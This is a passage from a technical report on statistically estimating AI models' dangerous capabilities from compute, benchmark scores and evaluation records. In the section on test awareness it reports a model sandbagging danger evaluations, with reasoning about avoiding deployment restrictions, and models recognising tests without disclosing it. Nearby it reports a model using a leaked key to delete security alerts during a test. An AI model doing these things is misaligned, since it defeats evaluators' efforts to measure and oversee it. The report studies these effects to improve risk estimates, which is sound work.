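When dangerous models are rare, the fitted slope is roughly the true slope plus the change in the logarithm of sensitivity per unit of the covariate. If sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.6 over ten points of ECI, a true slope of 0.14 per point will be estimated as about 0.10. If evaluators instead get better at elicitation every year, the slope on release date will be too steep, because part of the apparent growth in danger comes from better elicitation.

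Uneven detection can even make an unrelated factor look like a predictor. *Impact of Imperfect Disease Detection on the Identification of Risk Factors* (Combelles, Corbiere and colleagues, 2019) simulated 10,000 groups of animals, such as herds. One characteristic of the herds affected only how well farmers detected sick animals, but logistic regression often identified it as a cause of disease. Similarly, a developer with an excellent testing team could appear to make unusually dangerous models. Modelling the number of detected cases in each herd gave better results than recording only whether there was at least one. An evaluator should likewise record the number of passes, along with the tools and token budget used.

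A clean result is convincing only if a dangerous model would have got a different result. Suppose a round of attacks draws harmful behaviour from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a clean result then divides the odds of danger by nine. If the attacks instead work on 85% of acceptably safe models, a clean result cuts the odds by only a third.

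### Labels that record caution

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had treated as High in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) quoted chief executive Sam Altman calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Someone compiling a record from the news would list the model as High without qualification.

OpenAI's own system card is more cautious, saying that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out. The model was the first to pass preset levels on all three of OpenAI's cyber benchmarks. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for High. The model completed 80% of the simulated network attacks, up from 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. Its capture-the-flag results had not improved, and it solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of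 multi-stage attacks.

For this model, "High" means that OpenAI could not rule the capability out. Coding every such precautionary rating as a proven capability makes the fitted probabilities too high. A rating below High can also require strong evidence. On AI self-improvement, for example, OpenAI said its results ruled out High.

Using developers' risk labels as the outcome also makes the slope on release date too steep if developers become more cautious over time. OpenAI had already announced that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. It also treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology, as it did other recent models. If every new model gets the same label whatever its results, a regression on those labels will predict the developer's policy rather than the models' capabilities.

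An analyst can avoid much of this error by using two cut-offs, a lower one for OpenAI's benchmark levels and a higher one for the capability itself. GPT-5.3-Codex is above the lower cut-off and may or may not be above the higher one, so its contribution to the likelihood is the probability that θ exceeds the lower cut-off.

### Test ceilings and test awareness

A test cannot distinguish between two models that both solve nearly all of its tasks. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on this suite, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom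 America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November.

When the strongest models all score near a test's maximum, the regression underestimates the slope. A yes/no label is unaffected if its cut-off is far below the maximum, but the test can't show that a model has crossed a cut-off above the maximum. It is better to record a score near the maximum as a lower bound, such as "at least 16 hours", and treat the exact value as unknown in the regression.

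Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in UK AI Security Institute testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on it. But the evaluation group Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, and in some cases its reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

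It is unclear how much awareness of being tested affects danger evaluations. Anthropic's reviewers judged that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's behavioural audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. If more capable models are better at recognising tests and hold back more, the evaluations become less sensitive as capability rises, and the estimated slope is again too shallow.

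Tests can also produce false alarms. During OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex found a key in a log that the testers had left exposed, used it to delete security alerts, and then retrieved the flag. After OpenAI fixed this flaw, the model failed the scenario. An evaluator could reasonably call the first result a false alarm or a real demonstration of skill. If stronger models exploit more such flaws, counting these results as passes makes the pass rate rise more steeply with model strength.

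### How much a time horizon depends on the analysis

METR published a note in March 2026 on how much its time horizons depend on modelling choices. It had just corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, a penalty that made the curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The mistake tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, which would make a regression fitted to these horizons too steep.

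The logistic fit can also distort the time horizon, because models occasionally fail very easy tasks and those failures flatten the whole curve. In the note, changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
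|---|---|---|
| Other reasonable curves, recent models | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Private tasks only, Opus 4.6 | 40% lower (7 h 11 min) | Lower for most recent models |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths, frontier models | Perhaps 30% lower (0–60%) | Perhaps 20% higher (0–50%) |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours, recent models | 10–15% lower | Smaller effect |

The error in task lengths is large. About 80% of human attempts take between a third of the task's true length and three times that length, and when METR has no successful human attempt, it relies on an even rougher estimate. Even so, according to the note, the choice of tasks is the biggest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Most of the alternative analyses gave results within the published intervals.

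The trend is much more stable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of human completion times in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in those times could still shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which would not affect the slope on release date but would change which models count as dangerous. If horizons double every six months, the trend would cross a fixed cut-off about seven months earlier or later.

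### Which models enter the record

Evaluators concentrate on strong models from a few large developers. METR has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations that inform assessments of autonomy risks. It warns readers not to treat its list of time horizons as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 the list had no entries for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

Choosing models by their compute, date or benchmark scores doesn't bias the slope if the equation is right, though it leaves few weak models to estimate it from. Choosing models because evaluators already suspect danger does bias it. Suppose 10 of 100 weaker models and 50 of 100 stronger ones have a capability. Evaluators test all the stronger models. Among the weaker ones, they test the 10 dangerous models, which had already raised suspicion, and only 30 of the other 90. The recorded rates are then 25% and 50%,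 while the true rates are 10% and 50%, so the fitted logistic slope is half its true value.

Selective publication can also distort the record. Developers may not bother to publish disappointing results, and they have commercial and security reasons to withhold alarming ones. If they withheld half of all positive results at random, the estimated odds of danger would halve at every level of the covariates, lowering the intercept by 0.69 and leaving the slope unchanged. If they withheld positive results mainly for their strongest models, the estimated slope would be too shallow. Omitting negative results for weak models would also flatten the slope, because the weak models still in the record would look more dangerous than weak models are overall.

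### Correcting for missed detections

Epidemiologists have a standard correction for imperfect tests:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

In the invented record, six of 60 models tested positive, an observed rate of 10%. If sensitivity is 0.7 and there are no false alarms, the true rate is 0.10/0.7, or 14%, so about nine models have the capability and the tests missed about three. With the same sensitivity and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the corrected rate is 7.7%, below the observed rate. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, false alarms could account for every positive result. If no model tests positive, this correction can't recover missed cases at any sensitivity, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out for automated checks on customer-service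 software.

The same correction works inside a regression. The chance of a positive test becomes the sensitivity multiplied by the logistic curve, so with a sensitivity of 70% it levels off at 70% instead of 100%. The table shows this regression fitted to the invented record for three assumed sensitivities, assuming no false alarms. The record has 0, 1 and 5 positive tests at ECI 120, 135 and 150.

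| Assumed sensitivity | Positive tests the fit predicts | Slope per ECI point | Chance of danger at ECI 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.1, 0.8, 5.1 | 0.14 | 58% |
| 0.7 | 0.1, 0.8, 5.1 | 0.15 | 72% |
| 0.4 | 0.1, 0.9, 5.1 | 0.18 | 92% |

All three versions fit the data equally well for practical purposes. A good test of mostly safe models produces the same results as a poor test of models that are more likely to be dangerous, so the developer can't tell from the data alone whether the chance is 58% or 92%. The developer could estimate the sensitivity only from models that are almost certain to be dangerous, because a negative result for one of them is probably a miss. *Estimating a Logistic Discrimination Functions*, which develops this kind of regression, warns that the estimate may depend mostly on a small number of such cases.

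Medical researchers measure a test's sensitivity on people whose condition they already know. Habibzadeh, Habibzadeh and Yadollahie (2022), in *The apparent prevalence, the true prevalence*, reanalysed a Covid-19 survey in Andorra whose test had been checked on 48 infected and 48 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence was 10.5%, with an interval from 8.2% to 12.9%. Treating the test's error rates as exact would have given a misleadingly narrow interval of 10.3% to 10.8%. AI evaluators have no comparable set of models known to be dangerous on which to measure their tests' sensitivity.

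Several different tests of the same models can partly make up for that. McDonald and Hodgson (2018), in *Prior Precision, Prior Accuracy, and the Estimation of Disease Prevalence*, note that three tests give eight possible patterns of results, which is enough to estimate each test's error rates and the true prevalence of the condition. Their simulations show that confident prior assumptions help only if they are accurate. The usual version of this method assumes that the tests miss cases independently. This assumption is doubtful for AI, because a model that holds back on one danger evaluation will probably hold back on the others.

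An evaluator could instead retest some of the models that tested negative, with much more effort. If a thorough retest of 18 of the 54 negatives finds one dangerous model, this suggests that the original test missed about three in total and has a sensitivity of 67%. Because the retest found only one, the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from roughly 29% to 98%.

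## Training compute as a predictor

Training compute is the first predictor available to a developer. For a language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) times the number of training tokens. Each token requires about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter to pass through the network, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, therefore took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

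More compute pays for a larger model, more training text or both, and either one reduces the model's errors in predicting text. Scores on tests tend to rise as those errors fall, probably because predicting the next line of a program well takes some of the skill needed to write one. Within one model family the usual regression is

logit(score) = a + b·log₁₀(C)

where C is training compute, a sets the family's level and b is the gain in logits from ten times the compute. With the slope of 0.79 that Mertens and colleagues estimated for MMLU-Pro, a family that scores 20% at 10^23 FLOP should score 36% at 10^24 and 55% at 10^25.

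The curve is hard to fit using only data from its flat lower end. Epoch AI found in its 2023 study that prediction requires models to have made some progress already, because low scores give little indication of where a steep rise will begin. Analysts often face this problem with dangerous capabilities. If every small model in a family fails every task, the next larger model could be anywhere on the curve.

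### Why one line for all families fails

Model families can differ greatly in compute efficiency. In data from Mertens and colleagues, Google's Flan UL2 scored 16.6% on MMLU-Pro with 10^23.1 FLOP, while Nvidia's later Minitron 4B scored 18.0% with 10^21.4 FLOP, about a fiftieth as much.

The invented example below shows how this affects a regression. Both model families gain exactly one logit for each tenfold increase in compute, but family B needs 100 times as much compute as family A to reach the same score.

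| Training compute (FLOP) | Family A | Family B | One line for all six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 27% | | 31% |
| 10^23 | 50% | | 40% |
| 10^24 | 73% | 27% | 50% |
| 10^25 | | 50% | 60% |
| 10^26 | | 73% | 69% |

The pooled line has a slope of 0.4, less than half the slope within either family. If family A's developer trains its next model with 10^25 FLOP, family A's line predicts 88% and the pooled line predicts 60%.

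A separate intercept for each family would fix this example completely, but real families seem to differ in slope as well. Ho and colleagues fitted lines to three generations of Meta's Llama models, measuring capability on a general scale where GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are 0.56 units apart. Ten times the compute added about 0.41 units for the first generation, 0.46 for Llama 2 and 0.28 for Llama 3.1. They could not explain the lower figure. Each line rests on only four models, so it is sensible to give each family its own slope and partially pool the slopes, as for the intercepts.

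Differences between developers may also matter less for large models. The 1.1-logit gap between Microsoft and DeepSeek in the full MMLU-Pro study means that Microsoft needed about 1/27 of DeepSeek's compute to reach the same score. When Mertens and colleagues fitted only the larger half of the major developers' models, the difference in compute shrank to a factor of about 1.3. The slope on compute was 1.10 for the smaller half and 0.47 for the larger half. A single slope for all sizes would therefore overestimate the benefit of extra compute at the top of the range.

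### The most that a given amount of compute has allowed

*Prescriptive Scaling*, by Zhang and colleagues, estimates how high scores reach at each level of compute, without including model families in the regression. It uses about 5,000 existing evaluations, mostly from a public leaderboard for models with downloadable weights, and more than 2,000 that the researchers ran themselves. The models date from 2022 to 2026, and the main analysis covers six benchmarks. Most of the models are fine-tuned versions of a smaller number of base models, and the study assigns each of these its base model's training compute.

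For each benchmark they fitted the curve

q(z) = y₀ + L·σ(α + βz), with z = log₁₀(C)

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, y₀ is the lowest value of the curve and y₀ + L is its ceiling. The curve marks the 0.98 quantile, the score that 98% of models with that compute do not exceed.

An ordinary regression would find the average, so they used a lopsided penalty called the pinball loss. Apart from some smoothing, a model r points above the curve costs 0.98r and a model r points below it costs 0.02r. Raising the curve slightly saves 0.98 for every model above it and adds 0.02 for every model below. The savings and costs balance when

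0.98 × (share above) = 0.02 × (share below)

which happens when 2% of the models are above the curve.

To test whether the limits hold over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard into four periods, one up to June 2024 and one for each of the three quarters to March 2025. They fitted S-curves to each of the first three periods and checked them on the next. If a limit still holds, about 98% of the newer models should fall on or below it. On average, the S-curves missed that share by 2.2 percentage points, a more flexible curve by 2.4, and a constant limit that ignored compute by 3.6. This check is lenient, since even the constant limit's error was fairly small. On the pinball loss, which also counts how far models lie from the limit, the S-curve's loss was about 21% lower than the constant's.

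The limits were stable on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, graduate-level science questions (GPQA), hard reasoning tasks (BBH) and multi-step reasoning (MUSR). Newer models beat the old limits in mathematics and, to a lesser extent, in following instructions, mainly in the earliest comparison. In an independent reanalysis of the data released by Zhang and colleagues, an average of about 4.5% of newer models beat the limits on these two benchmarks, when only 2% should have.

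Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of periods only over the range of compute that both contained, so these tests do not cover extrapolation. Their results show that a limit at 10^24 FLOP in one quarter mostly still held at 10^24 FLOP in the next. They give no evidence about a model trained with ten times more compute than any before it, which frontier developers often want to assess.

The researchers' own evaluations included model families that appeared after the leaderboard closed in March 2025, such as Qwen3 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. The old limits still held for these models except in mathematics, where the limit rose mainly for models trained with a lot of compute. In a smaller set of frontier models, many of them closed, science scores rose clearly with compute, but scores on two mathematics tests showed no relation to it.

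### Why an upper quantile suits danger, and what it needs

At 10^24 FLOP, the upper-quantile limit for mathematics is 54%, while a median curve fitted to the same scores gives 21%. The median depends largely on how many mediocre fine-tunes people uploaded. The upper quantile is closer to what a competent group could get out of a base model trained with that much compute, which matters more if the weights are public and anyone can continue the training. The best scores after further training also rise steadily with compute, whereas base models trained with more compute sometimes score lower than those trained with less.

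An upper quantile of scores also bounds the base rate of dangerous models. Suppose evaluators call a model dangerous if it passes more than half of a set of cyber tasks, and the 0.98 quantile at 10^23 FLOP is 40%. Then fewer than 2% of models with that much compute are dangerous, at least among models like those in the record.

The highest score on record rises as people test more models, even if the models do not improve, and it can depend on a single strange result. One fine-tune of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48% in mathematics, while the next best model built on the same base scored 8%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such isolated high scores may come from leaked test questions or from tuning to the benchmark. For a general benchmark, it is reasonable to use a quantile that ignores such scores. In a danger evaluation, somebody should examine the outlier by hand,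 because it may be the one model that can do harm.

The main obstacle is that too few models have been evaluated for danger. If evaluators test 20 models with similar compute, there is a 67% chance (0.98^20) that none exceeds the true 0.98 quantile. They would need about 150 models for a 95% chance that at least one does. The leaderboard has hundreds of models in each period, but records of danger evaluations cover only dozens of models in total.

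With so few models, an analyst can estimate a lower quantile, such as the 80th percentile, or derive the 98th percentile from the hierarchical model. If model effects are normal, the 98th percentile of the success rate is μ + 2.05τ on the logit scale. For the earlier prediction of 62% with a τ of 0.6, that gives 85%. Deriving the percentile this way needs much less data, but it assumes that model effects are normal far out in the tail, where a small record can hardly test the assumption.

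Choosing carefully which models to test also helps. Zhang and colleagues designed a procedure that spreads evaluations over the range of compute and favours models that help estimate the curve precisely while using little of the evaluation budget. It recovered nearly the same limits with about 20% of the full budget, and 5% was enough on two benchmarks. However, the procedure chose from a large pool of models of every size. Danger evaluations rarely include small models, so evaluators would first have to widen the range of models they consider.

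No choice of quantile corrects for models missing from the record. If the developer with the best methods publishes no results, the estimated limit will be too low.

### What the FLOP count leaves out

Two models with equal training compute can differ in their algorithms, data quality and post-training (the training that follows the main run). Post-training matters much more for some abilities than others. In *Prescriptive Scaling*, base models were close to the limit on MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, but far below the limit in mathematics and instruction following. Compute therefore probably predicts what a model knows about pathogens better than it predicts whether the model can carry out a long cyberattack.

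Distillation also hides compute. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and retraining it with that model as the teacher. Its figure of 10^21.4 FLOP appears to cover only the retraining, so part of the fifty-fold saving over Flan UL2 comes from leaving out the compute used to train the larger model. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimates of algorithmic progress for this reason.

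The largest omission is now compute spent at run time. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and every model that advanced the frontier on the scale of Ho and colleagues after October 2024 was of this type. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models because their data did not record run-time compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes adding the two kinds of compute on a logarithmic scale:

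capability ≈ a·log(training compute) + b·log(run-time compute)

The paper calls this measure imperfect. In a regression that predicts danger, the second term would mostly reflect how the test was set up, because the evaluator decides how many tokens a model may use on each task. The same model can have several values for this term, and an attacker with more money can choose a higher one.

### The same ability for less compute each year

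Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine this with the falling price of hardware. In their model, hardware determines how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations produce. As both improve, more groups can afford a given level of performance (the "access effect"), and each group can achieve more with the same budget (the "performance effect"). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

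Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the models of the largest spenders and then spread. The improvements that let these capabilities spread also help the leaders, so the leaders usually stay ahead unless performance reaches a ceiling. But a dangerous capability does not become harmless when the leaders develop stronger models.

The speed of this spread is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that algorithms become 2 to 6 times more efficient each year. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is 6 times, with a range from 1 to 50, mostly because they could not estimate the slope on compute precisely. If the compute requirement halves every year, a capability that first appears at 10^26 FLOP needs about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP three years later. If the requirement falls sixfold every year, the capability needs about 5 × 10^23 FLOP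 by then, less than the training compute of Llama 3 8B.

In the regression, a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency has the same effect as a sixfold yearly increase in compute. With a slope of 0.79, it adds 0.79 × log₁₀ 6, or about 0.6, to the logit each year. A regression on compute alone would give two models trained with the same compute the same probability, even if one came out three years later. The later model's logit should be about 1.8 higher, which is enough to raise an estimate from 10% to 41%. Efficiency gains also mean that a compute level below which models were once safe will not stay safe, which is a problem for laws that use fixed thresholds.

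A steady annual correction may not be right either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that progress came in jumps and depended on scale. The switch from the LSTM, an older architecture, to the transformer accounted for 72% of the gains on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of compute. Very small models gained much less. Progress was also uneven in the MMLU-Pro regression, where efficiency rose about 7.5-fold between the first and last release periods, but all of that gain had appeared by the middle period.

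Small models have still improved greatly. Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the least compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell by a factor of 50. When they included smaller developers, it fell by a factor of nearly 8,000. *Prescriptive Scaling* estimates that the limit on scores for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% in mathematics, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of this rise comes from extra compute, since developers now train small models on far more text.

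### Persuasion, where the outcome is closer to harm

Most of this evidence concerns general benchmarks, but researchers have also regressed political persuasion, an ability with obvious potential for misuse, directly on compute. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants discussed a political issue with a model instructed to persuade them, and the researchers compared their views afterwards with those of a control group that had no such conversation. The 17 base models in the analysis of scale spanned more than four orders of magnitude in compute.

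| Models | Extra persuasion for ten times the compute (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Same post-training for every model | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Developers' own post-training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

Among open models given identical post-training, persuasion rose reliably with compute. Among models that developers had post-trained in their own ways, the slope could not be distinguished from zero. Its interval also includes the overall estimate of 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, so the result does not show that scale has stopped mattering at the frontier. But compute alone ranks finished products poorly. Two versions of GPT-4o with the same estimated compute differed by 3.5 points, as much as the overall line predicts from about 160 times more compute.

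Post-training can also make a small model dangerous. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least a dozen candidate replies. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or beat the older version of GPT-4o. A regression on training compute would have predicted a much smaller effect for Llama 3.1 8B than for GPT-4o.

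*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, tested single written messages from 24 language models on 25,982 American adults. Its analysis is close to the hierarchical model described above, with the logarithm of the number of parameters as the covariate and varying effects for the language model, the message and the political issue. Ten times more parameters added 2.9 points (interval 1.5 to 4.3).

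The standard deviation between models was 0.98 points, about the same as the effect of a 2.2-fold difference in size. This suggests that size predicted persuasion quite well among models with similar post-training. But even with 24 models and nearly 26,000 people, the interval for the standard deviation ran from 0.11 to 1.77 points.

No comparable regression on compute seems to exist yet for cyberattacks or biology. Using the slope from persuasion would be risky, because people may be hard to persuade beyond some point, and attacks on software don't face that limit.

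### When the compute figure is a guess

Developers no longer disclose the training compute of most frontier models, so analysts have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods. One multiplies parameters by training tokens, as above. The other multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reach, usually 30–50%. Epoch AI rates each record as "confident", "likely" or "speculative", which means it expects the true figure to be within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of the estimate, respectively, nine times out of ten.

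Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ by a factor of about 19, from 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP in the persuasion study to 10^27.6 FLOP in the MMLU-Pro study. With a slope of 0.79 logits per tenfold increase in compute, this difference changes the prediction by about one logit.

Random errors in a covariate also flatten its slope, an effect called attenuation. They spread the models out along the compute axis without changing their scores, so the same rise in score appears to need a larger rise in compute. For a straight-line regression with one covariate,

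estimated slope = true slope × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of true log compute across the models and E is the variance of the errors. The table applies this to a true slope of 0.79, assuming that every model's compute has the same degree of uncertainty. The wide record has a standard deviation of 1 on the log₁₀ scale, and the narrow one, which might contain only frontier models, has 0.5.

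| 90% of estimates within a factor of | Estimated slope, wide record | Estimated slope, narrow record |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 31 | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Attenuation is worst for frontier models, which have similar amounts of compute and the least certain estimates. It could partly explain the low slope that Mertens and colleagues found for larger models and the weak relation among developers' own models in the persuasion study. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the most doubtful estimates, compute remained the main driver of frontier performance.

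Errors in compute also distort the slopes of the other predictors. Suppose release date has no effect of its own but has a 0.8 correlation with compute. If compute is known to within a factor of 10 in the wide record, the regression gives slopes of 0.39 for compute and 0.32 for release date per standard deviation. It attributes part of compute's effect to release date because the compute figures are noisy.

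A flattened slope does little harm when the new model's compute is as uncertain as that of the models in the record, because the flattening already reflects that uncertainty. But a developer usually has a much more accurate figure for its own model, and the flattened slope then puts the prediction too close to the average. If the developer's model has 100 times the average compute in the record, and a model with average compute has a 50% success rate, the true line predicts 83% and the flattened line (slope 0.58) predicts 76%.

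An analyst can add another level to the hierarchical model to treat true compute as unknown:

log₁₀(C_estimated) ~ Normal(log₁₀(C_true), s²)

Epoch AI's ratings give s directly, as about 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. Correcting the slope with these values removes the flattening if the errors are random noise around the true value. If the estimates are cautious guesses, pulled towards what similar models used, the slope was less flattened to begin with and the correction would make it too steep.

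When other details are scarce, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores. These models will lie close to the fitted curve whatever their real compute, so including them makes compute look like a better predictor than it is. Epoch AI marks these estimates in its database and tells analysts to leave them out when studying how benchmark scores depend on compute.

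## General benchmark scores as a predictor

Model families differ so much in compute efficiency that no single line relating training compute to performance fits them all. Once a model is trained, its developer can measure its performance on benchmarks. Benchmark scores avoid the problem with compute if models with the same scores perform about equally well on harder tasks, regardless of training compute. Ruan and colleagues tested this assumption on 21 model families.

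### Observational scaling laws

A conventional scaling law needs a series of models that one developer trained at different sizes. Ruan and colleagues called their result an observational scaling law because they used 77 base models that already existed. These included general-purpose models such as Llama 2 and code models such as StarCoder. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability.

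The first step condenses each model's scores into a few numbers by principal component analysis. A principal component is a weighted sum of the scores. The method chooses the weights of the first component to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, and each later component captures as much as possible of what remains. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and was roughly an average of all the benchmarks. The next two emphasised reasoning and programming, and the three together accounted for about 97%. In symbols,

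B_im ≈ γ_i · S_m

where B_im is model m's score on benchmark i, S_m is the list of the model's components, and γ_i is the list of weights for that benchmark. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. The original equations use error rates, but they have the same form for success rates.

The second equation relates the components to training compute C_m:

S_m ≈ θ_f · log(C_m) + ν_f

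Here θ_f is how much family f gains from more compute, and ν_f is its starting level. Within families trained with a consistent recipe, a straight line of this form explained more than 90% of the variation in the first component.

The third equation predicts P_m, the model's success rate on some harder task:

logit(P_m) ≈ β · S_m + α

The whole method depends on the assumption that the coefficients β and α are the same for every family, so that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into general ability. Substituting the second equation into the third gives a line on log compute with its own slope and level for each family, as in the regressions on compute.

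An analyst can fit the third equation without knowing anyone's training compute. Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, and programming skill contributed most to the prediction. They also predicted several "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly at a certain scale, using only models weaker than Llama 2 7B. Some of these abilities followed a smooth S-curve once enough models were plotted.

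To estimate danger, we would set P_m to the pass rate in a danger evaluation, which is a use Ruan and colleagues did not try. Using three components and a constant would mean fitting four coefficients. Only six of the 60 models in the invented record have the capability, which is hardly enough to fit more than one component.

### Missing scores and saturated tests

Principal component analysis needs a nearly complete table of scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) points out that the tables used for observational scaling laws were missing less than 5% of their entries. Its own table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks is 76.7% empty, and some benchmarks have results for only two models. The data Ho and colleagues used for the ECI are just as sparse, with 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible total.

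The ECI replaces the components with a formula that psychologists developed for students who sat different exams:

expected score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

In this formula, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, C_m is the model's ability (its ECI) and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α_b controls how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The fitted abilities, difficulties and slopes are those that best reproduce the recorded scores, and missing scores don't affect the fit.

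Suppose benchmarks A and B both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scored 73% on A and 27% on B. The logits of those scores are about +1 and −1, so the model is 10 points above A's difficulty and 10 points below B's, which makes B 20 points harder than A. If a second model scored 50% on A and a third scored 50% on B, the third is 20 points more capable than the second, even though they have no benchmark in common.

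The curve also accounts for saturated tests. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a model 20 points above the benchmark's difficulty should score 98.5%, and a model 30 points above should score 99.8%. An average of raw scores would treat the two as nearly equal. In the ECI, scores this close to the ceiling provide little information about ability, so harder tests largely determine the estimates for both models. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI. Almost every model scores near zero on very new benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think the estimated difficulties of these benchmarks are probably somewhat too high.

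The scores alone don't determine the scale. Predictions don't change if you add 50 to every ability and difficulty, or if you double all of them and halve every slope. Two numbers therefore have to be set by convention. Ho and colleagues gave the benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, while the published ECI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because those two scores are fixed, they have no margin of error, and the interval for any other model shows how precisely it can be placed on a scale set by the two.

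These intervals can be wide. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 an ECI score of 126.2, with an interval from 120.8 to 130.1. If this is a 90% interval, the standard error is about 2.8 points. Errors in ECI scores flatten the slope on the ECI, just as errors in compute flatten the slope on compute. In the invented record, with 20 models at each of 120, 135 and 150, scores have a standard deviation of about 12 points, so errors of this size would shrink the slope by only about 5%. They would shrink it by a third in a record of frontier models with a standard deviation of 4 points.

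### Does general ability predict danger?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence in *Safetywashing*, which tests whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. They used the first principal component of 12 general benchmarks as a capability score for 26 chat models, then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The safety benchmarks included the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. Ren and colleagues counted a model as safer if it had less of this knowledge, so their WMDP correlations are negative. The table reverses the signs, so a positive correlation means that hazardous knowledge rises with ability.

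| Field of hazardous knowledge | Rank correlation with general capability | Rank correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

These correlations are high even by the standards of general benchmarks, which had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. The comparison slightly favors the capability score, which combines 12 tests and is therefore less noisy than any one of them.

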